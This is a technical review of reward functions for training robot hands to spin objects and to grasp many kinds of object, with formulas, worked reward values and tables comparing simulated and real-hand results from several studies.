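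In 30-second trials, the policy turned heavy objects by 24 radians on average, almost four full turns, and rarely dropped them. It turned irregular objects by 19 radians. Most failures happened because the fingertips touched the object in the wrong places and couldn't hold it stably. With objects less than 4 cm wide, the fingers collided with one another.

Although the reward had no term for which fingers should touch the object, the hand learned to lift and replace its fingers in turn. The motion also depended on the training objects, since a policy trained only on balls learned a more dynamic motion that failed on more complex shapes.

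### Rewarding the angle turned

In *Rotating without Seeing*, Yin, Huang and colleagues (2023) let the object lie on the palm, where it can slide and roll. They covered one side of an Allegro hand with 16 sensors that report only touch or no touch. In this setting, the simulator's angular velocity was very noisy, and policies trained on it often ended up "vibrating around a specific pose".

Angular velocity describes a single moment. If an object shakes ten times a second and the reward is based on its speed at the same point in every swing, the hand can earn the full reward without any net rotation. Yin's team therefore rewarded the angle turned since the previous step, clipped to ±0.157 radians. Forward and backward turns within that limit cancel. At ten steps a second, the limit corresponds to a quarter turn per second, about three times the speed limit used by Qi and colleagues.

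They also dropped the pose penalty and added a penalty of 50 for a fall. The rotation reward, with a weight of 20, is at most 3.14 per step, so a fall cancels the reward from about 16 steps at full speed. A small reward, at most 0.1 per step, keeps the fingertips near the object. Episodes end early if the object drifts too far from the middle of the palm or its long axis tilts too far from the rotation axis.

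On the real hand, the policy averaged 3.4 turns in 30 seconds on five objects similar to those in training and 2.5 on five everyday objects, including an apple and a rubber duck. Yin and colleagues say that the new rotation term gave consistent turning across training runs, but their measured ablations all concern the sensors, and they give no figures for the version that vibrated.

### A moving goal for arbitrary axes

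In *AnyRotate*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2024) wanted a single policy that could turn an object about any axis with the hand in any orientation, including palm down. A reward for angular velocity worked for one fixed axis, but with many axes the hand learned to hold the object firmly and hardly turn it.

They suspect that the policy became too cautious because small random movements could make the hand drop the object. At low speeds, the measured rotation axis is also noisy, so a velocity reward does little to guide the policy out of this behaviour.

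Their solution was to set a goal 30° ahead of the object's current orientation and set another whenever the hand reached it. The main rewards were:

- a term that grows as six points around the object approach their goal positions
- 5 times the angle turned in the step, clipped to ±0.025 radians, which at 20 steps a second is again 0.5 rad/s
- a bonus of 10 for each goal.

Turning the object by 30° at or below the speed limit earns 2.6 from the second term and 10 from the bonus. The bonus restores an incentive for speed, because a faster hand reaches more goals. Doubling the speed from 0.6 to 1.2 rad/s adds about 11 per second in bonuses, while the penalty for exceeding 0.6 rad/s subtracts only 6 per second if it works as the text describes. The printed formula would reward slow rotation instead. The rest of the deterrent against speed has to come from the other penalties and the risk of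 a fall. The penalty is 50 for a fall or for a rotation axis that strays more than 45° from the intended one.

Penalties for effort and unusual poses, and rewards for fingertip contact, can also encourage the hand to hold still. Yang and colleagues therefore left these terms out until the policy averaged one goal per episode, and brought them to full strength when it averaged two.

The moving goal solved the problem in simulation, but the policy that received this reward also received the goal's orientation as an input during training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. The hand turned the object faster when the goals were closer together, completing 1.77 turns in 30 seconds with goals 30° apart and 1.30 with goals 50° apart.

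A real hand with touch sensors rotated objects about the vertical axis by an average of 1.57 turns in 30 seconds with the palm up, 1.33 with the palm down and 0.91 with the thumb down. Objects with sharp corners were difficult because the fingers sometimes got stuck on the corners.

### Keeping a pen level

A pen held by the fingertips has no palm beneath it, and a small tilt moves its ends a long way. A 15 cm pen tilted by 20°, for example, has one end about 5 cm higher than the other. In *Lessons from Learning to Spin "Pens"*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) kept the rotation reward and the usual penalties, and added a penalty on the height difference between the pen's highest and lowest points.

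Without this term, the simulated motion looked similar at first glance, but the pen tilted at certain moments. The team reports that such motions could barely succeed when replayed on a real hand.

The starting positions mattered too. When every episode began near the same grasp, the fingers never let go, and the pen turned less than a full revolution. The team solved this by starting episodes from six grasps taken from different moments in human pen spinning. The reward was the same in both cases, so it was not enough on its own to make the policy regrip.

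Even the level motion didn't transfer directly. A policy that used camera images typically turned the pen by 90° with the thumb and index finger and then dropped it. After further training on real movements, the final policy turned ten pen-like objects by 3.7 radians on average, a little more than half a turn. Wang and colleagues also show runs of several revolutions, but their success rate counts any trial that reaches 180°. *WM-Craftnet* (2026) uses a similar test, which requires more than half a turn in 20 seconds.

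### Speed limits, wobble and drift in newer rewards

The 0.5 rad/s limit from 2022 is still in use. *UniLab* (2026) applies it to two different hands, and *One Hand to Rule Them All* (2026) uses a clipped rotation reward of the same form for several hands. *DexPort* (2026) allows 4 rad/s for a screwdriver handle. The handle in its simulator turns on a fixed joint and can't fall, so a higher limit is probably safe.

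*Aero Hand Open* (2026) has no speed limit. Its reward for each step of 0.05 seconds is

0.05 · (ω_z − ‖change in action‖² − 100 · 1[cube falls]),

where ω_z is the cube's speed about the vertical axis. A fall costs 5, which equals five seconds of spinning at 1 rad/s but only one second at 5 rad/s. The faster the hand spins the cube, the sooner it earns back the penalty, although a fall also ends the episode. The penalty on changes in action indirectly limits speed by discouraging commands that the hand's motors can't follow.

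Wobble needs a separate term, because an object can turn at the right speed about the chosen axis while also tipping about another. *Robust In-Hand Manipulation via Priors in Reinforcement Learning and Mechanical Design* (2026) rewards rotation about the chosen axis and penalises rotation about other axes. It also adds a reward for grasp quality and a penalty on linear velocity, meant to stop the hand from shifting the object instead of rolling it. The rotation term counts only movement in the desired direction, so it could favour rocking the object, like the one-sided progress reward described earlier. The penalties for torque and work make this less rewarding.

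Other designers have kept the moving goal. *Closing the Reality Gap* sets each new target 90° from the cube's current orientation. *Tactile In-Hand Object Rotation* (2026) rewards both clipped progress and closeness to a target, and introduces its contact rewards and penalties gradually. It penalises angular speeds outside a set range, so it also penalises holding the object still if that range excludes zero.

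### Better rewards or better models of the hand

The four earlier studies also compared policies on real hands without changing the rotation reward.

| Study | What the better policy had | Result without it | Result with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, heavy objects | Running estimates of the object's properties | 1.5 turns | 3.8 turns |
| Yin and colleagues, everyday objects | Touch sensors | 0.3 turns | 2.5 turns |
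| Yang and colleagues, horizontal x-axis, palm down | Detailed touch sensing | 0.35 turns | 1.33 turns |
| Wang and colleagues, ten pen-like objects | Further training on 45 real trajectories | 24% success | 65% success |

The estimates in the first row came from a second network, which compared the commands sent to the joints with the joints' actual movements over the past 1.5 seconds. For the last row, the team replayed simulated motions on the real hand and kept those that turned the pen more than one full revolution.

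These gains came from better information about the object or from real movement data. The evidence for changes to the reward consists mostly of descriptions, videos and simulated learning curves. It suggests that the reward often determines whether a policy learns to spin the object, while sensing and real data determine how much of the skill carries over to a real hand. However, the studies didn't compare rewards on a real hand as thoroughly as they compared sensors and training data, so the relative size of the effects is uncertain.

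Work on long and small objects has since focused on making policies work on real hands. According to *DexNDM* (Liu, Wang and Yi, 2025), difficulty transferring policies from simulation had largely limited earlier systems to simple shapes, certain sizes, fixed wrist positions or custom-built hands. *DexNDM* trains a policy in simulation, then uses real data to learn a model of how each joint of the hand responds. As *DexFormer* (2026) describes it, *DexNDM* uses this model to train a second controller that corrects the first policy's commands. Modelling each joint separately reduces the amount of real data needed, and the robot collects the data with little human help.

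Liu and colleagues report that a single policy turned small objects, animal shapes and objects up to 5.33 times as long as they were wide. It turned them about several axes and with the wrist in different positions. The project page, *Dexterous In-Hand Rotation via Joint-Wise Neural Dynamics Model*, also shows objects 3 cm thick and up to 20 cm long.

*DexCtrl* (2025) supports the same explanation. Its policy adjusts the settings of the hand's joint controller at every step. In tests on twelve unfamiliar objects, this adjustment helped much more on the real hand than in simulation.

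*DexMani* (2026) reports that training with guidance derived from human manipulation led to faster learning and higher final success in simulated cap unscrewing on four different hands.

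## Rewards for grasping many kinds of object with a multi-fingered hand, from 2022

The rewards for spinning an object are designed for a hand that already holds it. One policy that has to pick up thousands of different objects needs a single reward that guides the fingers to a good place on each of them. The contact rule from *DexPoint* (2022) and *GOTT* requires the thumb and another finger to touch the object but does not specify where.

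### Why the object's centre is a poor target

Simulators usually report one position for each object, often near its centre, so the simplest reward increases as the fingers approach that point. The table uses the kernel exp(−10d), where d is the distance in metres between the fingertips and the centre.

| Object and position of the fingertips | Distance to the centre | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ball 6 cm wide, on its surface | 3 cm | 0.74 |
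| Ball 16 cm wide, on its surface | 8 cm | 0.45 |
| Bowl 16 cm wide, on the rim | 8 cm | 0.45 |
| The same bowl, in the hollow and touching nothing | 3 cm | 0.74 |
| Hammer, on the handle | 12 cm | 0.30 |
| Hammer, just below the head | 2 cm | 0.82 |

Equally good grasps of the two balls earn different rewards. With the bowl, a hand hovering in the hollow earns more than one holding the rim. With the hammer, the reward is higher for a grip that might lift it well but would be awkward for hitting a nail.

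Using the distance to the nearest point on the object's surface would treat both balls alike and remove the advantage of hovering. But it would still reward reaching for the hammer's head as much as its handle, and all the fingers could still gather on one side.

Measuring distance to an object's centre works better when every object is small. *HANDFUL* (Foong, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated four-fingered LEAP Hand on blocks about 2.5 to 3 cm wide. Its success test requires the grasping fingers to be within 7 cm of the block's centre. That limit is generous for a block, but a good grip on the rim of the bowl would fail.

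### Success on DexGraspNet, 2023–2026

UniDexGrasp (2023) combined a grasp proposal generator with a policy that takes a goal as input. UniDexGrasp++ (2023) added a curriculum based on object geometry and alternated between training a general policy and training specialist policies. UniGraspTransformer later simplified distillation, in which one policy learns to copy the actions of others.

In *SECOND-Grasp*, Shin, Ko and colleagues (2026) compare these systems on DexGraspNet, a large collection of object models. They trained their own policy on 3,200 objects and tested it on 141 new objects from familiar categories and 100 from new ones, following the split used in earlier work. The table also includes DemoGrasp, which adapts one demonstrated movement to each object.

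| Policy | New objects, familiar categories | New categories | New categories, using vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniDexGrasp | 74.3% | 70.8% | 65.1% |
| UniDexGrasp++ | 84.3% | 83.1% | 76.7% |
| UniGraspTransformer | 89.2% | 88.3% | 86.8% |
| DemoGrasp | 95.5% | 94.4% | 90.1% |
| Shin and colleagues | 98.2% | 97.7% | 94.9% |

The first two columns use exact measurements from the simulator. These scores improve steadily, but it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the rewards, because the systems also differ in their training methods. For instance, UniDexGrasp++ scored 12.3 points higher than its predecessor on new categories, and it mainly changed how the policy was trained.

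Part of UniDexGrasp's reward design reappears in newer work. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ETac*, followed it for the lifting term in their own reward, which trains a simulated Shadow hand to grasp by touch alone:

r_lift = 1.5 · (f_z − 2Δh).

Here f_z is the upward force on the base of the hand and Δh is how far the object still has to rise. The term applies only while the hand is within 12 cm of the object and the distances from the object to the five fingertips add up to at most 25 cm.

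If these distances are measured to the object's centre, the gate can stay closed during a good grasp. Five fingertips on the rim of the 16 cm bowl are each 8 cm from its centre, for a total of 40 cm, so the hand would earn no lifting reward however well it held the bowl. Xu and colleagues tested a cube, an egg, a rock and a soda can, which are compact enough to avoid most of this problem.

The lifting term can also be negative. If the object is 20 cm below its target, the hand loses reward by entering the gate unless f_z exceeds 0.4. A separate contact reward reduces this disincentive. It equals the fraction of hand parts touching the object plus five times the fraction of sensor points in contact, or −0.5 if nothing touches the object. A hand with half its parts and a tenth of its sensor points in contact therefore earns 1.5 more per step than one that touches nothing.

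### Measuring from the farthest finger

Shukla and colleagues chose an approximate surface distance for their catching policy. The formula, given in the first section, subtracts an estimated radius r from the distance D between the object's centre and the farthest fingertip. The approximation is faster to compute than true distances between the hand and the object's mesh.

The radius does less than the name "surface distance" suggests. The reward can also be written as

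exp(−10(D − r)) = exp(10r) · exp(−10D).

For any one object, subtracting the radius only multiplies a centre-distance reward by a constant. Good grasps of both balls are then worth 1, but the finger positions that earn the most on each ball stay the same. Fingers 3 cm from the centre of the bowl would earn about 1.65, still more than the 1 they would earn on its rim. This matters less with solid objects because the surface stops the fingers before they reach the centre.

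Shukla and colleagues trained the policy on seven simple shapes in Isaac Gym. They compared five rewards there and in MuJoCo, which computes contacts differently. Every version also had rewards for bringing the palm near the object and for the object's height. The table shows the share of successful catches.

| Reward for the grasp | Isaac Gym, underhand | Isaac Gym, overhand | MuJoCo, underhand | MuJoCo, overhand |
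|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farthest fingertip | 79.5% | 60.0% | 81.6% | 22.1% |
| Double weight on palm distance | 73.8% | 58.5% | 16.2% | 8.2% |
| Time that the object stays in the hand | 17.1% | 31.2% | 18.0% | 10.2% |
| Contact with fingers and palm | 9.0% | 22.9% | 5.8% | 3.4% |
| Farthest fingertip and contact, half weight each | 33.1% | 31.1% | 15.3% | 1.1% |

In Isaac Gym, the training simulator, the fingertip reward beat the palm reward by only 5.7 points underhand and 1.5 overhand. In MuJoCo, the underhand gap was 65 points. The palm reward doesn't require the fingers to close around the object, so the policy trained with it may have relied on details of Isaac Gym's contacts that MuJoCo doesn't reproduce.

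The comparison never tests the fingertip reward without the radius, so the benefit may come entirely from measuring the farthest finger and using a steeper kernel. The reported confidence intervals are about as wide as the number of test throws alone would produce, so they probably leave out differences between training runs. Those differences alone are unlikely to explain a gap of 65 points.

### When contact rewards help

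The contact reward in the fourth row increased with the number of fingers touching the object, up to three, and added a bonus for palm contact. It did badly, even though contact was essential in the *GOTT* ablation. A likely reason is that a thrown object reaches the hand quickly, so the fingers have to start closing before contact, when this reward provides no signal. By contrast, an object on a table stays in place while the policy explores.

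Alexiev, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *See to Reach, Feel to Grasp*, show that a contact reward can work well when another controller brings the hand to the object. During training, a simple arm controller moves the palm to a fixed position relative to the object. The policy controls a 20-joint hand, and its reward is a weighted sum of three terms:

- coverage, Σ wᵢ · 1[the inner surface of hand part i is in contact]
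- height, which rises as the object leaves the table and stops rising at a set limit
- hold, which pays at every step while the object is near a goal above the table.

The coverage term does not depend on a specific position on the object, so the same formula applies to a bowl, a ball or a hammer. It also excludes contact on the backs of the fingers. Contact is still rewarded during the lift, so raising the object adds reward without reducing the coverage term, provided the grip holds.

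Coverage favours grasps that wrap around the object. If all parts had equal weight, a grasp that touched 12 parts would earn three times as much as a fingertip pinch that touched four. Such a reward suits a bottle better than a coin lying on a table. The printed definition specifies the surface of the hand but not what has to touch it. If the code counts contact with the table or another finger, an empty fist could earn coverage.

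The policy also outputs a grasp score that determines when the arm lifts. The policy learns this timing from the task reward, without labels for stable grasps, because lifting too early tends to lose the height and hold rewards and lifting late postpones them.

The trained policy grasped 96% of the 78 objects in the YCB collection, which were used in training, and 95% of 3,028 objects sampled from another collection. Each test lasted 30 seconds and allowed repeated attempts. The success rate per attempt was 85%.

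Alexiev and colleagues did not vary the reward, but they also used it to train a competing policy adapted from RobustDexGrasp, which controlled the arm and hand together and received a point cloud of the object. The competing policy grasped 98% and 97% of the two collections, so this reward can train two quite different systems. When the object moved during the attempt, the competing policy succeeded 8% of the time and their own policy 92%. That difference comes from how the systems divide the work between arm and hand, and from the competing policy having trained only on stationary objects.

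### Following a reference grasp

None of these rewards can tell a hammer's handle from its head. Shin and colleagues therefore choose a region of each object before training starts, in four steps:

1. A vision-language model looks at four pictures of the object and marks two to four parts that a hand could grasp.
2. A segmentation model traces the outline of each part.
3. A program combines the outlines into a region on the object's surface and gives more confidence to areas that several views agree on.
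4. It removes points that do not belong with the most confident ones.

The last step tests whether a straight line between two surface points stays inside the object. A line from the far side of a mug's handle to the mug's body crosses empty space, so this test can separate the handle from the body.

Another program then finds joint angles that bring the thumb to one side of the region and the other fingertips to the other. The result is only a rough reference pose. The reward measures how closely the hand matches it:

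r_track = exp(−7 · wrist distance − 2 · wrist rotation error − 0.12 · sum of joint errors).

Suppose the wrist is 5 cm and 0.2 radians away from the reference, and 20 joints are each off by 0.1 radians. The value is then exp(−0.99) ≈ 0.37. (The text says that only the reference joint angles guide training, but the printed formula also compares the wrist.)

The policy receives 0.55 · κ · r_track for the pose, plus 0.25 · r_track while a fingertip touches the chosen region. The weight κ falls to a minimum of 0.15 over the first 80 steps of a 200-step episode, after which the pose term is at most 0.08 and the contact term at most 0.25. The reference therefore has the most influence during the approach, and the hand can adjust its grip afterwards, unlike in motion tracking.

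These terms supplement the ordinary rewards for approaching the object, lifting it, and bringing it to a goal. The ablation shows how much each added term contributes.

| Reward | New objects, familiar categories | New categories |
|---|---|---|
| Approach, lift and goal only | 90.8% | 89.0% |
| With the reference pose | 93.8% | 92.8% |
| With the pose and unrefined contact region | 97.9% | 96.9% |
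| With the pose and refined contact region | 98.2% | 97.7% |

The guidance reduced failures by about four fifths. This is good evidence for the reward because the policy does not receive the pose or region as input. The last step, refinement, added less than one point, and the paper lists only one random seed, so that gain may be noise.

In the first row, ordinary lifting rewards in this training set-up already matched UniGraspTransformer's benchmark scores above and beat UniDexGrasp's by 16 to 18 points. Most of the improvement since 2023 therefore did not require a better way to decide where the fingers should go.

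The rate of successful lifts does not show how often a hand grips the wrong part of an object. On new object categories, Shin and colleagues found that DemoGrasp lifted 94.4% of objects, but it lifted them with its fingertips within 4 cm of the intended region in only 33.7% of attempts. Their own policy did this in 88.9%. The 4 cm limit is loose for objects 6 to 15 cm in size, and the comparison favours their policy because it was trained for this goal. It is also unclear how their finished policy selects the part to grip, since they say that it no longer needs the contact region.

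### Leaving fingers free for the next task

A grasp can be secure and still use fingers that the hand will need later. In *HANDFUL*, the hand has to keep hold of a small block while it pushes another block, presses a button, twists a knob, opens a drawer or picks up a second block. The designers divide the fingers into a set M that holds the first block and a set J that stays free. Two terms carry this choice:

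7.5 · (average over M of exp(−20d)) − min(1.5, total contact force from J on the block),

where d is the distance from each contact point to the block. The palm also counts as part of M. Further terms pay up to 2 for bringing the palm to the block, 2.5 for having all the points in M close to it, and 40 for moving the block to its goal.

The penalty of at most 1.5 is small compared with the maximum reward of 52. It can still work because putting an additional finger on the block earns no reward, so the policy gains little by doing so.

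Foong and colleagues trained nine grasping policies with different finger sets and hand positions. The policies succeeded in about 95% of attempts at the first grasp, with little variation between them, but the resulting grasps differed widely in how well they allowed a second one. When the team trained a second policy to pick up another block from each of these grasps, the average of the best success rates ranged from 0% to 78%.

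The table compares the selected grasp with a version in which every finger counts as active throughout. The figures are averages over five training runs.

| Second task | Some fingers kept free | All fingers active |
|---|---|---|
| Push another block | 69.9% | 66.7% |
| Press a button | 77.8% | 44.3% |
| Twist a knob | 61.5% | 49.4% |
| Pull a drawer | 78.9% | 59.0% |
| Pick up a second block | 76.5% | 0.0% |

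Reserving fingers helped most when the second task needed several of them or a clear space in the hand. Removing the reward's division of fingers also removes the choice among different finger sets, so the comparison with the second column measures the combined effect of both. The button result without reserved fingers also had a spread of 41 points between runs.

The real robot completed both tasks in 34 of 75 trials. In 27 of the 41 failures, it completed the second task but dropped the first block. The robot only replayed movements from simulation, so it could not tighten a slipping grip.

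### The terms side by side

| Study | What guides the fingers | What rewards lifting |
|---|---|---|
| Shukla and colleagues | 4 · exp(−10(D − r)) for the farthest fingertip | Up to 1 for height; another 4 for nearness to the palm |
| Xu and colleagues | Penalty for hand and fingertip distance; reward for contact on more parts and a larger area | 1.5 · (f_z − 2Δh) when the hand is close; +1 for success and −2 for failure |
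| Foong and colleagues | Nearness of chosen fingers and the palm; penalty for contact by the others | Up to 40 for nearness to the goal |
| Shin and colleagues | Match with a reference pose; more while a fingertip touches the chosen region | Lift, goal and bonus terms |
| Alexiev and colleagues | Contact on the inner surfaces of the hand | Capped height, plus a reward for staying near the goal |

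The coverage reward specifies which parts of the hand should touch the object, the reference grasp specifies which part of the object to hold, and *HANDFUL* specifies which fingers to use. A designer could combine them, for example by rewarding inner-surface contact only on a hammer's handle. The farthest-finger reward doesn't specify any part of the object, and works best when a firm hold from any side is enough.

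### Gains from observations, curricula and distillation

Better information about the object can also help a policy grasp more shapes. *DexRepNet++* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes the object relative to the hand. A grid of 1,000 small cells attached to the palm records which cells the object occupies. For selected points on the hand, the policy also receives the distance to the nearest point on the object's surface, the direction the surface faces there, and a description of the local shape.

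The policy thus gets the true distance from each part of the hand to the object's surface, which Shukla and colleagues only approximate in their reward. It can also recognise a familiar edge or handle on an unfamiliar object. After training on 40 objects, it grasped 87.9% of more than 5,000 new ones in simulation. On a real hand, success reached 85% with several cameras and exceeded 75% with a partial view. Better observations can therefore replace much of the variety in the training set. These results can't be compared directly with the DexGraspNet scores because the test objects differ.

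Several of the other studies tested changes that left the reward alone. The table sets them beside the main reward ablations.

| Change | Kind of change | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farthest fingertip instead of palm distance, underhand in MuJoCo | Reward | 16.2% | 81.6% |
| Reference pose and refined contact region, new categories | Reward | 89.0% | 97.7% |
| Touch sensors across the hand instead of the object's exact pose | Observation | 63.0% | 84.5% |
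| Gap between commanded and measured joint angles instead of the angles alone | Observation | 91% | 96% |
| Gradually changing torque limits, underhand in MuJoCo | Curriculum | 43.8% | 81.6% |
| Copying a trained policy instead of learning directly from noisy positions, underhand in Isaac Gym | Distillation | 2.2% | 54.4% |
| Learned lifting signal instead of a five-second timer | Coordination with the arm | 73% | 96% |

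The third row comes from Xu and colleagues, who used the same reward with and without touch. Sensors only on the fingertips gave 72.9%. Contact gives the policy some information about the object's size and shape, which even an exact object pose does not provide. Their results cover four objects in simulation.

As in *GOTT*, joint commands and measurements can reveal contact, because the measured angle lags behind the commanded angle when an object blocks a finger. Alexiev and colleagues used this difference to train a policy that receives no images, object positions or force measurements. They also blended the policy's commands with typical human hand postures. An even blend gave 96% success, compared with 91% without human postures and 28% with human postures alone.

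Shukla and colleagues' torque curriculum raised the limit on simulated joint torques to twice its nominal value while increasing the penalty for exceeding the nominal value. Removing the curriculum lowered underhand success by only 4 points in the training simulator but by 38 points in MuJoCo. Removing the fingertip reward produced the same pattern, so a comparison in the training simulator alone would have missed most of the benefit of either change.

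Distillation was necessary because camera positions are noisy and the object is sometimes out of view. The team first trained a policy on exact positions, then trained a second policy to copy it using camera-like data. In Isaac Gym, the copy succeeded in 54.4% of underhand catches, compared with 79.5% for the original.

### Long, large and heavy objects

The catching policy lost about 5 points on irregular shapes that it had not trained on, but about 20 on long ones. Shukla and colleagues attribute the larger drop to fast rotation, which the policy's inputs do not describe. The reward may also have contributed, because it uses a single radius, which fits a long object badly. Their tests do not separate the two explanations, but throwing long objects without spin could.

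Performance also fell by about 20 points for very heavy or very large objects, compared with about 5 points for objects up to 0.6 kg or 1,000 cm³. On the real robot, the policy caught 14 of 36 underhand throws and 13 of 36 overhand ones. Each kind of object was thrown only 12 times per policy, too few to show whether plush, soft or bouncy objects were hardest to catch.

Most of the other results are averages over large collections, which can hide a group of thin or heavy objects that a policy nearly always fails to grasp. The success rate of Shin and colleagues' policy fell from 97.7% on new DexGraspNet categories to 79.8% and 77.8% on two outside collections, even though the team rescaled the objects to 6 to 15 cm. They tested only a simulated hand without an arm. Alexiev and colleagues report that their real hand grasped all 29 objects they tried, but they did not repeat the trials to measure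 how reliably it grasped each one.
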